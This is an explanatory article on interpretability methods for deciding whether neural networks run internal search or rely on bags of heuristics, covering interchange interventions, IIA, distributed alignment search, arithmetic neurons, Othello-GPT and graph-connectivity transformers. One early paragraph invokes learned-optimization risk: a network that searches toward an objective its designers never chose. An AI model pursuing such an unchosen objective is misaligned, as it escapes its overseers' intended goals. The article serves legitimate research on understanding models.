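# How to describe neural networks that mix search with learned heuristics

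## How is the claim that a network runs a search algorithm tested?

A search algorithm generates candidate states or paths step by step and selects among them. The textbook example is breadth-first search, which finds the shortest route from a start to a target in a graph. A graph is a set of points (vertices) with lines (edges) between some of them. Breadth-first search lists every vertex one edge away from the start, then every vertex two edges away, and so on until it finds the target. The vertices reached at the latest step form the *frontier*.

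Neural networks can learn to solve the same kind of problem from examples alone, without a built-in search procedure. Some of these networks internally behave like a known search algorithm on short or easy instances. On the rest, they fail or rely on shortcut rules, which map surface features of an input to an answer without exploring candidates. What to call such a network is an open question, and it only makes sense if there is a way to test whether a network searches at all.

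### Why right answers are not enough

Training examples specify what a network should output, but not how it should compute it. For example, the formulas "(A and B) or C" and "(A or C) and (B or C)" always have the same truth value, so no list of correct answers can show which one a network computes. For this reason, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) used a task of this form as a testbed in *Bucketing the Good Apples*.

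Networks trained on the same task can learn different algorithms. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) examined networks that had learned modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock, so that 9 + 5 = 2 on a twelve-hour dial. Some of these networks use the "Clock" algorithm, which turns each number into an angle and adds the angles. Others, with a different width or a different strength of attention (the mechanism that moves information between positions in the input), use a different geometric method, the "Pizza" algorithm, often in several imperfect copies at once. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) found that Clock and Pizza networks look alike when described more abstractly, since both carry out an approximate version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem.

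A transformer can find paths by a method that doesn't resemble a search. The transformers in *Spectral Journey* (2025) learned to predict shortest paths by comparing distances between embeddings, the vectors that a network assigns to parts of its input. The paper contrasts them with earlier six-layer networks, trained to find paths in binary trees, whose computation does resemble a search because it repeats a step at each layer.

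The difference matters for AI safety because of how Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, define an optimizer. On their definition a system is an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle without running any such procedure, so it is not an optimizer, however well it does its job. A network that does search may do so for an objective its designers never chose, and may pursue it competently in situations unlike its training. Because the definition concerns internal structure, behaviour cannot settle whether a given network meets it. (Hubinger and colleagues grant in a footnote that search may turn out to be neither necessary nor sufficient for the coherent pursuit of an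 objective, which is what ultimately worries them.)

Testing the claim therefore requires examining the network's internals, but this can mislead too. A common tool is the probe, a small model trained to read some quantity from a network's activations, the numbers its units take on for a given input. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) describes a tiny network that adds three numbers. One hidden unit holds the sum of the first two numbers, another the third number, and another the sum of all three. Only the unit with the full sum feeds the output. A probe recovers the sum of the first two numbers perfectly, even though the network never uses it.

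Patterns that look like search are also weak evidence for it. Coconut is a language model that carries out intermediate reasoning in internal vectors instead of words. Earlier work had found that on graph tasks it seemed to keep several candidate paths open at once and narrow them down step by step, as if exploring breadth-first. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) measured the probability that models give to the start node's children after one internal vector and to its grandchildren after two. Matched control models reproduced the pattern or inverted it. The pattern is therefore not specific to the mechanism proposed to explain it, and a network may not use the candidate paths that can be read out of it.

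### Swapping a frontier

A network uses a value, rather than merely containing it, if changing the value changes the output in the right way. Geiger and colleagues first write the hypothesis as a *high-level model*, a small causal model of the supposed algorithm with named variables and a rule for computing each from the others. For the adder, the model might first compute S = x + y and then output S + z. An *alignment* then matches S to some part of the network's activations.

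The experimenter runs the network on two inputs, a *base* such as (1, 2, 3) and a *source* such as (4, 5, 6). On the source, S is 9. Replacing the base's S with 9 in the high-level model changes the model's output to 9 + 3 = 12. The network should also output 12 after an *interchange intervention*, in which the experimenter copies the matching activations from the source run into the base run. The adder that misled the probe fails this test because its output stays at 6 when the experimenter copies the unit with the partial sum.

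Geiger and colleagues tried the method on arithmetic and language tasks. Extending it to breadth-first search requires a high-level model with a variable such as "frontier after step 1". Suppose the task is to name the vertex two steps away from s. The base graph has the edges s-a, a-t and b-u, and the source graph has only the edge s-b. After one step from s, the frontier is {a} in the base and {b} in the source. The search on the base graph would normally follow a-t and reach t, but if the source's frontier is copied in, it follows the base graph's edge b-u and reaches u.

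The answer u is wrong for the base graph, where no path connects s to b. A network is unlikely to output u unless it extends whatever frontier it holds.

Now suppose the aligned activations hold only the total number of edges, and the network has learned some rule from totals to answers. The source s-b has one edge, as does another source consisting of s-a alone. Both swaps copy the number 1, so the network must give the same answer after each. The search model predicts t after s-a and u after s-b, so at least one of the swaps must fail.

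A network that counts the edges at each vertex is harder to detect. Suppose it picks whichever of a and b has more edges and names that vertex's neighbour other than s. On the base graph it correctly answers t, since a has two edges and b has one. With the counts from the s-b source copied in, it answers u, as a network that searches would. A source with the edges s-b, a-t and a-u distinguishes the two. The frontier is still {b}, so a network that searches would answer u, but a now has the most edges, so the network that counts edges still answers t.

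| Source graph | Frontier copied into the base | Search predicts | Network using the total edge count | Network comparing edges at a and b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s-a | {a} | t | some answer | t |
| s-b | {b} | u | the same answer as for s-a | u |
| s-b, a-t, a-u | {b} | u | t | t |

A single successful swap thus proves little, and experimenters run many. The usual summary is *interchange intervention accuracy*, or IIA, the share of interventions after which the network gives the output that the high-level model predicts. For a network N, a high-level model H, a variable V and an alignment Π that assigns some activations Π(V) to it,

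$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{1}{|I|^2}\sum_{b,\,s\,\in\, I} \mathbb{1}\Big[\,\mathrm{Int}(H, b, s, V) = \mathrm{Int}(N, b, s, \Pi(V))\,\Big]$$

where I is the set of inputs, Int(M, b, s, V) stands for the output of M on base b when V takes the value it has on source s, and the bracket counts 1 if the two outputs agree and 0 if they do not. With more than a handful of inputs nobody can run every pair, so in practice the score comes from a random sample.

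A low score is evidence against only one high-level model under one alignment, and a network that fails the frontier test may still be searching in another way. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024) proposes that the networks it studies search from all vertices at once. On this hypothesis, each vertex's embedding stores the set of vertices reachable from it within some number of steps, and each layer merges that set with the set stored for a vertex on its boundary. The reachable set can therefore double in size at each layer, whereas a frontier advances by one edge. A test that looks only for the frontier after each step could miss this kind of search.

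How far the score can part company with behaviour is clearest in a network small enough to check by hand. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, built one that computes "p and q". Coding True as 1 and False as 0, it has two hidden units,

$$h_1 = 0.45p + 0.05q, \qquad h_2 = 0.05p + 0.5q,$$

and it answers True when h₁ + h₂ exceeds 1. It gets all four possible inputs right. The hypothesis is that h₁ carries the value of p and h₂ the value of q, with the output combining them. Four inputs give 16 ordered pairs of base and source, and with two variables to swap that makes 32 interventions. The network agrees with the high-level model on 26 of them, an IIA of 81.25%.

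One failure occurs when h₁ is copied from the source (True, False) into the base (False, True). The high-level model then has p true from the source and q true from the base, so it predicts True. But the network adds 0.45 and 0.5, gets 0.95, and answers False. On ordinary inputs, the small cross-weights of 0.05 make up the shortfall, because each unit carries a little information about the other's variable.

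The 81.25% agreement seems much less impressive after working through the other interventions. The hypothesis predicts True in eight of the 32 cases, and the network matches it in only two of them. In both, the experimenter copied the input (True, True) into itself, which changes nothing. The other 24 matches are all cases where the hypothesis predicts False, so a device that always answered False would score 75%.

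Geiger and colleagues then applied one step of a training method that rewards the network for giving the high-level model's output after a swap. The weights moved slightly (0.45 became 0.5012, for instance), and IIA rose to 100%. Both versions of the network give the same answers to the four inputs, but the high-level model describes only the retrained one exactly.

### Finding a variable spread over many units

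These tests depend on knowing where to make the swap. Early work matched each variable to its own group of units and tried the candidate groups one by one. But a network's variables need not be stored in separate groups of units, so a failed swap may only mean that the experimenter divided the activations incorrectly.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate this with another network for "p and q", whose two hidden units hold the inputs rotated by 20 degrees:

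$$h_1 = 0.94p - 0.34q, \qquad h_2 = 0.34p + 0.94q.$$

The network answers True when the sum exceeds 1.8, and again it is right on all four inputs. Suppose the base is (False, True) and the source is (True, True). Copying the value of p from the source should turn the answer to True. Copying h₁ gives 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, which is too low, so the network answers False. Rotating the pair of activations back by 20 degrees makes the first coordinate exactly p and the second exactly q. Replacing the first coordinate with the source's and rotating forward again gives 0.60 + 1.28 = 1.88, so the network answers True. Under this rotated alignment, every intervention gives the answer the algorithm predicts, which shows that the network does contain the variable p, in a direction that runs across both units.

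Their method, *distributed alignment search*, learns the rotation. The experimenter picks a layer and a number of dimensions for each variable. An orthogonal matrix R, which rotates (and possibly reflects) the activations without stretching them, turns the base activations h_b and the source activations h_s into new coordinates. The dimensions assigned to the variable come from the source, the others stay as they are in the base, and R⁻¹ turns the result back:

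$$h^{*} = R^{-1}\big(P_0 R\,h_b + P_1 R\,h_s\big)$$

Here P₁ keeps the variable's dimensions and P₀ keeps the rest. The network then computes an output from h\*. Gradient descent adjusts R so that this output matches the high-level model's prediction as often as possible, while the network's weights stay frozen. The variable's dimensions after this optimization span a *subspace* of the activations, and the pairing of the variable with that subspace is the alignment.

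Distributed alignment search can find much better alignments than testing groups of units one by one. Geiger and colleagues trained a small network to decide whether two pairs of objects have the same relation, meaning that both pairs match or neither does. The natural algorithm computes whether each pair matches, then compares the two results. In the first layer of a network with 16 units per layer, distributed alignment search reached an IIA of 1.00 for this algorithm. The best alignment found by testing groups of units reached 0.60, where chance is 0.50. A rival algorithm, which stores the first object and leaves all the work to the last step, also solves the task, but its IIA stayed near 0.5 throughout. The swaps therefore distinguished two hypotheses that predict the same outputs.

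A subspace can score perfectly on this test and still be mislabeled. In a language task from the same paper, the network had to judge whether one sentence entails another when the two differ in a single word. Distributed alignment search found a subspace in BERT, a pretrained language model, that behaved perfectly as the variable "the first word entails the second". A second rotation inside that subspace then split it almost perfectly into the identities of the two words, so the subspace stored the words and not the relation between them. A subspace labeled as the frontier could be mislabeled in the same way. If it stored only the edges that touch s, copying it from the source would carry b across, and later layers could compute the frontier from it. The swap would then succeed even though the network had not yet performed any step of the search at that layer. A test for search therefore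 also has to check whether the subspace can be split in this way.

A test can also find an alignment in a network that does not run the algorithm. Geiger and colleagues ran their method on untrained networks with random weights, which solve the matching task no better than chance. The method could not raise IIA in small networks, but it did when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the input, because with enough random connections, some directions happen to change the output the way the algorithm predicts.

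This problem gets much worse when alignments can be more than rotations. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that, under fairly weak assumptions, an arbitrarily complex alignment can match any network perfectly to any algorithm. In its experiments, non-linear alignments reached an IIA of over 80% on randomly initialised networks. The general proof doesn't apply to linear alignments, but these miss whatever a network encodes non-linearly. An IIA for a supposed search algorithm therefore means little unless we know what kind of alignment produced it and what IIA the same procedure gives on an untrained network of the same size.

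### Exact and approximate abstraction

The theory behind these tests goes by the name of causal abstraction. It sets a strict standard, which *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) puts in terms of order: intervening on the network and then translating the result into the high-level model's variables should give the same thing as translating first and then making the corresponding intervention on the high-level model. In symbols, with τ as the translation, N as the network, H as the high-level model, x as an input and i as an intervention,

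$$\tau\big(N_i(x)\big) = H_{\tau(i)}\big(\tau(x)\big).$$

The high-level model is an *exact abstraction* of the network if the equation holds for every input and every intervention that has a counterpart in the high-level model, so a single counterexample refutes the claim.

Swaps can check only part of the strict condition, because an interchange intervention inserts values that some real input produces, while the condition also covers values that no input would produce. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) therefore defines a weaker relation, interchange abstraction, which requires agreement only for values that inputs can produce. IIA is more lenient still, since it compares only final outputs and ignores the variables in between. *PLOT* (2026) notes that a high IIA supports the proposed match on the pairs that the experimenter ran but does not by itself establish an exact abstraction.

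Few networks of any size would pass the strict test, so *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) also defines *approximate abstraction*, which is a matter of degree. It requires a measure of similarity between the network's result and the high-level model's, a probability distribution over interventions, and a statistic, such as the average, to summarize the similarities in one number. If that number clears a chosen cutoff, the high-level model counts as an approximate abstraction of the network. IIA is the special case in which similarity is 1 when the outputs match and 0 otherwise, and the statistic is the mean.

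IIA depends on the distribution of base and source inputs. If base and source are always the same input, the swap changes nothing, and Geiger and colleagues point out that IIA then reduces to ordinary accuracy. Any network that answers correctly would score 100%. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) observes that the theory does not specify which interventions to evaluate. For a path-finding network, researchers have to decide how often the two graphs have different frontiers and how often the swap should change the answer. Those choices can make the same network look more or less like a searcher, and researchers still have to decide how high the score should be.

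Scores near 100% or near chance are fairly easy to interpret, but scores in the middle are not. Li and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2-small, an early language model, on a logical formula of the "(A and B) or C" kind, and tested whether a location partway through the network already held the final answer. IIA was about 0.78. The inputs fell into two groups, according to whether "A and B" was true. Swaps within either group mostly agreed with the hypothesis, while swaps between the groups mostly did not. A noisy copy of the answer, correct about four times in five, could have produced the same score.

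Two path-finding networks could both score 0.8 and differ just as much. Suppose the first fails to track the frontier in a fifth of all swaps, scattered over graphs of every size. The second tracks it in every swap between graphs with short paths and fails in every other swap, but four-fifths of the sampled pairs happened to have short paths. The score alone can't show whether the hypothesis of breadth-first search is a little wrong everywhere, as it is for the first network, or exactly right on some inputs and useless on the others, as it is for the second.

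## What is a bag of heuristics, and how does it differ from search?

When a network fails a test for search on some inputs, a common proposal is that it handles them with a *bag of heuristics*, a large collection of narrow shortcut rules whose combined effects produce the output. The phrase's current use comes from *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024), which concluded that language models do sums neither with a general procedure, like the column addition that children learn, nor from memory.

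### How votes add up to an answer

They mainly studied Llama3-8B, a language model that reads every whole number up to 1,000 as a single unit of text. Given "226 − 68 =", it has to produce 158 in one go, without writing out intermediate steps.

To find the components that compute the answer, Nikankin and colleagues also ran the model on a second prompt, such as "21 + 17 =", and copied the activations of one component at a time into the run on the first prompt. They counted a component as important if copying its activations made 158 less likely or 38 more likely. This is the same operation as an interchange intervention, but here it only locates components, because there is no high-level model from which to predict the new output.

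The important components form a *circuit*. A few attention heads (the separate units within an attention layer) copy the two numbers and the operator to the last position in the prompt. From layer 16 onwards, the multilayer perceptrons, or MLPs, turn them into an answer there. MLPs are the parts of a transformer that process each position on its own. To check whether the circuit was complete, the researchers replaced everything outside it with average activations and computed its *faithfulness*,

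$$F(C) = \frac{NL(C) - NL(\emptyset)}{NL(M) - NL(\emptyset)}$$

Here NL is the logit of the correct answer (its score before the model converts scores into probabilities) divided by the highest logit. C is the circuit, M is the whole model, and ∅ is the model with every component averaged out. Faithfulness averaged 0.96 across the four arithmetic operations. The circuit stayed highly faithful with only about 200 neurons (1.5% of the total) in each of the later MLP layers.

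Each neuron in an MLP adds a fixed vector to the output, scaled by the neuron's activation:

$$h_{out} = \sum_n h_n v_n$$

The vector raises the logits of some answers, so a neuron can act as a rule that favours those answers when the input fits a certain pattern. Nikankin and colleagues plotted each neuron's activation against the two operands and found recognisable patterns. Some neurons activate when an operand or the result lies in a range, such as subtractions with results between 150 and 180. Others activate for a particular remainder (results divisible by 8) or digit pattern (results with a 5 in the tens place).

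They then automated the classification. If a rule covers k prompts, the program takes the k prompts on which the neuron is most active and counts how many the rule covers. For rules about results, it also weighs how strongly the neuron's vector promotes the correct answer. An overlap above 60% counts as a match, and a neuron can match several rules. They classified 91% of the 3,200 top neurons for each operation this way. That figure depends partly on the researchers' choices, because they drew up the list of rule types by eye and set the threshold after estimating the false matches by hand.

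An invented example shows how such rules could add up to an answer. Suppose that for 226 − 68, one neuron adds a point to every number from 150 to 180, another to every number ending in 8, and a third to every number that leaves remainder 2 when divided by 3. The first two rules leave 158, 168 and 178, and only 158 also satisfies the third. So 158 gets three points and every other number gets at most two, even though no single rule identifies the answer.

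To test whether the model really depends on such votes, Nikankin and colleagues switched off all neurons of one type and compared the prompts to which that rule applies with prompts to which it doesn't. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, on the prompts to which the rule applies, and by less on the others. Accuracy didn't collapse, partly because other rules still voted for the right answer. In another experiment, they switched off neurons from all the rules that apply to a given prompt, which reduced accuracy far more than switching off the same number from rules that don't apply. In Pythia-6.9B, switching off 25 neurons per layer from the applicable rules brought accuracy close to zero at every training snapshot they examined.

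Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 problems that the model got right with 50 that it got wrong. More heuristic neurons applied to the problems it got wrong, but together they raised the correct answer's logit slightly less. The errors therefore seem to come from heuristics that add too little to the correct answer's logit, rather than from a lack of applicable heuristics, although a slight difference between two samples of 50 is weak evidence.

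### Parts of something more orderly?

The ablations show that these neurons matter on the problems that fit their patterns, but the model could still be using an algorithm, because parts of an algorithm could behave the same way. If a model had a separate component for each digit, a neuron in the units component might well respond to even results, and removing it would reduce accuracy on only some problems.

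*Modular Arithmetic* (Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2025) presents evidence for such machinery. The researchers selected groups of neurons that track the units, tens or hundreds, and swapped one group at a time. With 347 + 231 = 578 as the base and 261 + 512 = 773 as the source, swapping the units group should give 573. In Llama3-8B, swaps changed the base answer to the predicted one in 51% of additions for the units, 33% for the tens and 68.5% for the hundreds. In the larger Llama3-70B, the rates were 24%, 15% and 33.5%. Since base and source differed in every digit, no swap could succeed by leaving the answer unchanged, so these rates are more informative than an IIA that includes swaps that should do nothing. But they are far from 100%, even though each is the rate for the best of several neuron groups.

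Baeumel and colleagues also examined the neurons most sensitive to each digit. The units group included a neuron for even results, and the hundreds group included one for results from 900 to 999. They suggest that Nikankin's heuristic neurons may be fragments of digit circuits, but call their analysis preliminary. The digit circuits aren't a complete addition algorithm either, because some other part of the model must handle carries. When the source's units digits produced a carry, swapping the units group usually changed the units digit without adding 1 to the tens.

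The rules also seem to be about numbers rather than notation. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) compared bare sums, Python code and word problems in three Llama models, and found a compact set of important neurons common to all three formats. Llama3-8B sometimes solved a problem in code or words but failed on the bare sum. Copying the activations of about 50 of these neurons per layer from the successful run repaired over 97% of these failures in addition and subtraction, while copying random neurons repaired almost none. However, the successful run had already solved the same problem, so the copied activations may have carried the answer across, which makes the result better evidence of where the model stores the answer than of how it computes it.

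### Addition by trigonometry

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) reached a seemingly opposite conclusion in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*. They studied sums of numbers from 0 to 99 in three models, two of which Nikankin and colleagues had also used. They argue that the models use a version of the Clock algorithm, which works by adding angles.

According to Kantamneni and Tegmark, the models represent a number a by its position along a line and on four circles, a shape they call a generalized helix. The coordinates are

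$$B(a) = \Big[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T}\Big] \quad\text{for } T = 2, 5, 10, 100$$

Positions on the circle with T = 10 repeat every ten numbers, so a number's position there gives its last digit, and the circle with T = 2 shows whether it is even. To test whether the model GPT-J uses this helix, researchers ran it on a sum with the wrong first number and replaced that number's activations with a helix fitted to the right one. At the best layer, this raised the logit of the right answer by 7.21. Copying the actual activations raised it by 8.34, a standard statistical summary with as many dimensions as the helix by 6.13, and a polynomial fit by 3.09.

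In GPT-J, attention heads carry the helices for a and b to the last position. MLPs in layers 14 to 18 then build the helix for a + b, and later MLPs read the answer from it. But Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate how the first group of MLPs turns the helices for a and b into the helix for their sum. They suspect that these MLPs use a trigonometric identity such as cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b. They therefore did not observe the addition itself, which a bag of neurons could carry out.

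The two accounts may largely describe one computation at two levels. Suppose a neuron receives the input cos(2π(s − 4)/5) from the circle with T = 5, where s is the sum. This input is 1 when s is 4, 9, 14 and so on, 0.31 when s is one away from those values, and −0.81 when s is two away. If the neuron stays off below 0.5, it fires only for sums that leave remainder 4 when divided by 5. Nikankin and colleagues would classify it as a remainder rule, and Kantamneni and Tegmark would say it reads the helix. The slower circle with T = 100 could produce range rules in the same way.

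In small networks trained on modular arithmetic, the match with such waves can be very close. *Assign and Add* (2026) reports a neuron whose input follows a theoretically predicted wave almost perfectly over all pairs of operands. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) reports a stronger test that removed all variation in the MLP activations except five wave components. Those five were both sufficient and necessary to preserve the networks' solution.

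The match is less close in large language models. Nikankin and colleagues regard wave-like features as only part of the mechanism, and their list includes remainders after division by 7, 11 and 13, which circles with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100 don't directly provide. Their account also covers multiplication and division, whereas the helix did worse than the statistical summary when GPT-J multiplied by 1.5 or divided by 5. Kantamneni and Tegmark worked mainly on GPT-J and found that the helix for a + b explained less in Llama3.1-8B, which they think may use additional algorithms. The two-level reading is therefore plausible for two-digit addition in GPT-J but much less certain for Llama.

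Swapping the whole sum can't settle the question, because any method of addition must produce the sum somewhere. A stricter test would be to copy only the circles that encode the last digit. If the base sum is 57 and the source sum is 83, the model should then answer 53. The digit swaps by Baeumel and colleagues come close to this test, and their mixed success is consistent with a model that is partly organised this way.

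### A board game played by rules of thumb

Unlike arithmetic, the board game Othello has obvious intermediate states to look for, because a position results from all the moves before it. A move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. Othello-GPT is a small eight-layer transformer that receives a list of moves, but never the board itself, and predicts which moves are legal next.

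Earlier researchers could read the state of each square from Othello-GPT's activations and edit it there. Baldwin (2024) reports in *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations* that simple edits almost always made the network output only moves that were legal on the edited board. So Othello-GPT computes the state of the board and uses it to produce legal moves. Adam Karvonen, Can Rager and two co-authors asked how it does each of these steps in *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong.

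They traced one rule in detail. When a player has just moved to A4 and the squares B4 and C4 are occupied, a neuron in an early layer marks B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. Another neuron blocks this if B4 is empty. The rule doesn't apply to similar lines elsewhere on the board, and it sometimes misfires, but later layers then correct the error. The network's estimate of a square often changes back and forth from layer to layer, as one would expect if many unreliable rules contributed to it.

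The evidence on legal moves is broader. For 75.2% of the 1,036 local patterns that can make a move legal, a neuron in the middle layers almost perfectly detects the pattern or a small group of patterns that includes it. But switching off such a neuron in layers 3 to 6 had only a small effect, lowering the probability of the associated move by 1.5% on average and changing that of other moves by 0.03%. Switching one off in the last layer raised the probability of the associated move by 15%, so neurons there suppress moves.

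The effect is specific to the right move, which supports the bag-of-heuristics explanation, but it is small, so no single neuron accounts for much. The post, an interim report, presents this explanation as a best guess. Its results could not rule out that the network also learned a single compact algorithm.

Another difficulty, raised in a reader's comment on the post, is that the obvious algorithm, updating the board after each move as a person would, may not fit into a transformer. To compute which discs change colour, the network needs the colours left by the previous move. It finishes computing those only in its later layers, too late for the same layers to use them at the next move. A bag of heuristics may therefore be close to the best that this architecture can do. If so, Othello-GPT is weak evidence about whether a network would learn shortcuts instead of a step-by-step algorithm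 in a task where the algorithm does fit.

### Two meanings of "heuristic"

Neither addition nor listing legal moves requires search, so these studies contrast a bag of rules with algorithms other than search. Comparing a bag of rules with search introduces a second meaning of "heuristic", because many search algorithms contain a component called a heuristic.

A\*, a standard method for finding routes, keeps a list of places it could explore next and always picks the place n with the lowest value of

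$$f(n) = g(n) + h(n)$$

where g(n) is the length of the best route found so far from the start to n, and h(n) is an estimate of the distance left. On a map, h could be the straight-line distance to the target. Textbooks call h a heuristic, but it only decides which candidates A\* examines first. If h is zero everywhere, A\* still finds the shortest route and merely examines more places. Monte Carlo tree search, which game-playing programs use to explore possible moves, likewise often relies on learned estimates to choose which moves to examine and to judge the positions they lead to. Finding such estimates inside a network is no reason to call it a mixture of search and something else.

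A shortcut rule replaces the search. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) uses "heuristics" in this sense when it contrasts look-ahead with "collections of simple heuristics".

A network can use the same quantity to guide a search or to choose an answer directly. For example, it might count the edges at each vertex to decide which vertex to explore first, or it might answer with the vertex that has the most edges, as some graph networks do. A neuron that counts edges looks the same in both cases, so researchers have to trace what the later layers do with the count to tell which method the network uses.

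Changing the count should help tell the cases apart. A\* returns a shortest route as long as h never overestimates the distance left. Lowering h for one vertex may therefore make A\* explore that vertex sooner, but it can't make the final route longer. In a network that answers directly from the score, the same change can replace a right answer with a wrong one. The difference is less clear in a network with a fixed number of layers, where a search that explores extra vertices may run out of steps.

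The distinction also becomes less clear as the estimates improve. If h were always exactly right, the program could reach the target by following h from vertex to vertex without exploring alternatives, so a network that had learned such an h would not need to search.

### Telling a search from a bag of shortcuts

A network whose neurons follow narrow rules may still be running a search. For example, a network that runs breadth-first search might contain a neuron for "if a is on the frontier and a is joined to t, add t". The evidence for or against search has to come from how such rules work together. The arithmetic and Othello studies suggest what to look for, though applying their lessons to search goes beyond what they tested.

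If a network searches, an experimenter should be able to swap its intermediate candidates with predictable effects, as in the frontier test. The swapped value needs to be a candidate, as Othello-GPT shows. Researchers can edit its internal board with predictable results, yet the best guess is that a bag of heuristics computes that board. The board describes the current position, and the network doesn't have to compare it with any alternative. Better evidence of search would come from a path that the network evaluated and rejected. If an experimenter makes that path look shorter than the chosen path, the network's answer should switch to it.

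A search also repeats the same step at several depths. Breadth-first search finds the neighbours of the frontier in the same way whether the frontier is one edge from the start or five. A bag of heuristics might instead contain one set of rules for targets two edges away and another for targets three edges away. Researchers could put the same vertex on the frontier at different steps and check whether the network continues to the same neighbours each time. They could also leave certain edges out of the second step during training, then test whether the network follows them at that step. Failing this second test would not rule out a search, because each layer of an ordinary transformer has its own weights and may have to learn the step separately.

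Errors are the easiest evidence to collect. A search that runs out of layers should fail on long paths, whatever the rest of the graph looks like. A heuristic should fail wherever the feature it relies on is misleading, even on short paths. Longer paths often come with larger graphs and more edges, so the comparison needs pairs of graphs with the same path length that differ only in the suspected feature.

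Patterns of errors can also be misleading. When GPT-J gives a wrong number in addition, it is off by exactly 10 in more than 70% of cases. These errors seem to come from how the model reads out its answer, so they are weak evidence about how it adds. Its logits rise and fall with a period of ten, so numbers 10 above and 10 below the right answer also get high logits. Failing to carry could also produce answers that are 10 too low, but Kantamneni and Tegmark found that such answers did not come disproportionately from sums that need a carry. A path-finding network could likewise search correctly and still go wrong when it turns the result into an output. A search guided by a poor estimate could also fail on the same graphs as a shortcut, if both rely on the same feature.

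## Why do some networks search short instances and fail or guess on long ones?

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so a search inside it can take only a limited number of steps. On longer instances the search doesn't finish, and training determines whether the network uses a shortcut rule instead. In *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026) worked out how this happens in the simple problem of deciding which pairs of vertices in a graph are connected by a path.

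### How far a few layers can reach

One way to solve this problem is to multiply matrices. The *adjacency matrix* M of a graph has a 1 in row i and column j if an edge joins vertices i and j, and a 0 otherwise. Ye and colleagues also put a 1 in every diagonal entry, which gives each vertex an edge to itself. The entry of Mᵏ for i and j then counts the k-step walks from i to j, including those that stay at a vertex for a step or more. It is positive exactly when j is at most k edges away from i.

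Raising M to higher powers explores the graph outwards from every vertex at once, much as breadth-first search does from a single vertex. This is search only in a weak sense, because the method determines which vertices are reachable without choosing between paths.

The proofs concern a simplified network called the Disentangled Transformer. It has only attention layers, and each layer appends its result to the existing activations instead of adding it to them, which makes the computation easier to trace. For a graph with n vertices, the network starts from h₀ = [I, M], where I is the identity matrix, and layer ℓ computes

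$$h_\ell = \Big[\,h_{\ell-1},\ \tfrac{1}{n}\,\mathrm{ReLU}\big(h_{\ell-1} W_\ell\, h_{\ell-1}^{\top}\big)\,h_{\ell-1}\Big]$$

Here W_ℓ holds the learned weights, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. At the end, the network adds up all the n × n blocks it has collected and classifies i and j as connected if their entry in the sum is positive.

Suppose every W_ℓ is the identity matrix. Two vertices get a positive attention score if their rows share a vertex. Initially each row contains the vertex itself and its neighbours, so vertices up to two edges apart get a positive score. The first layer then copies the neighbours of one into the row of the other, which extends the reach to three edges. In matrix terms, M² times M gives M³. The next layer multiplies M⁶ by M³ and gets M⁹. Each layer triples the reach, so L layers decide connectivity correctly whenever no two connected vertices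 are more than 3ᴸ edges apart.

Ye and colleagues also prove that no non-negative weights can do better. For any such weights, the network makes a mistake on some graph containing a shortest path of 3ᴸ + 1 edges. If some layer links two unconnected vertices, one can build a graph that keeps this mistake and also contains a chain of that length. If no layer does, information travels at most 3ᴸ edges, so the network fails to link the two ends of the chain. The capacity of the simplified network is therefore exactly 3ᴸ, or 9 edges for two layers and 27 for three.

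Trained networks had the same limits. Simplified networks with two layers were at least 99% accurate only on pairs up to 9 edges apart, and those with three layers only on pairs up to 27 edges apart. A standard two-layer transformer also stopped being reliable beyond 9 edges, although the proof doesn't cover it.

### One weight matrix, two methods

The weights of the simplified network can carry out matrix powering and a shortcut rule at the same time. Ye and colleagues show this with an argument from symmetry. Renumbering the vertices of a graph doesn't change which of them are connected, so they consider networks in which every layer treats all vertices alike. With non-negative weights, such a layer must have the form

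$$W = A \otimes I + B \otimes J$$

where J is the matrix with a 1 in every entry. In a one-layer network, W consists of four n × n blocks, because the input consists of the two blocks I and M. If all vertices are treated alike, each block can hold only two different numbers, one for its diagonal entries and one for all the others. Any such block equals aI + bJ for some a and b. The 2 × 2 matrix A collects the four values of a, B collects the four values of b, and the symbol ⊗ means that each value multiplies its own copy of I or J.

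The two terms do very different things. In the block that compares M with M, the attention scores are

$$M(aI + bJ)M^{\top} = a\,M^2 + b\,dd^{\top}$$

where d lists the *degree* of each vertex, the number of its edges including the one to itself. The first term counts two-step walks, so it depends on how the graph is connected. The second multiplies the degrees of the two vertices, however far apart they are. In dense random graphs, vertices with many edges are usually connected, so a high product is a good sign of a connection. Ye and colleagues call the two terms the algorithmic channel and the heuristic channel. The network adds them together on every input, rather than switching from one to the other.

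The methods give different results on a graph of two separate triangles. Within a triangle every entry of M is 1, and between the triangles every entry is 0. Multiplying M by itself gives 3 for each pair in the same triangle, since a two-step walk can pass through any of the three vertices, and multiplying by M again gives 9. The entries between the triangles stay at 0 in every power of M. But each vertex has degree 3, so the product of degrees is 9 for every pair, including pairs in different triangles.

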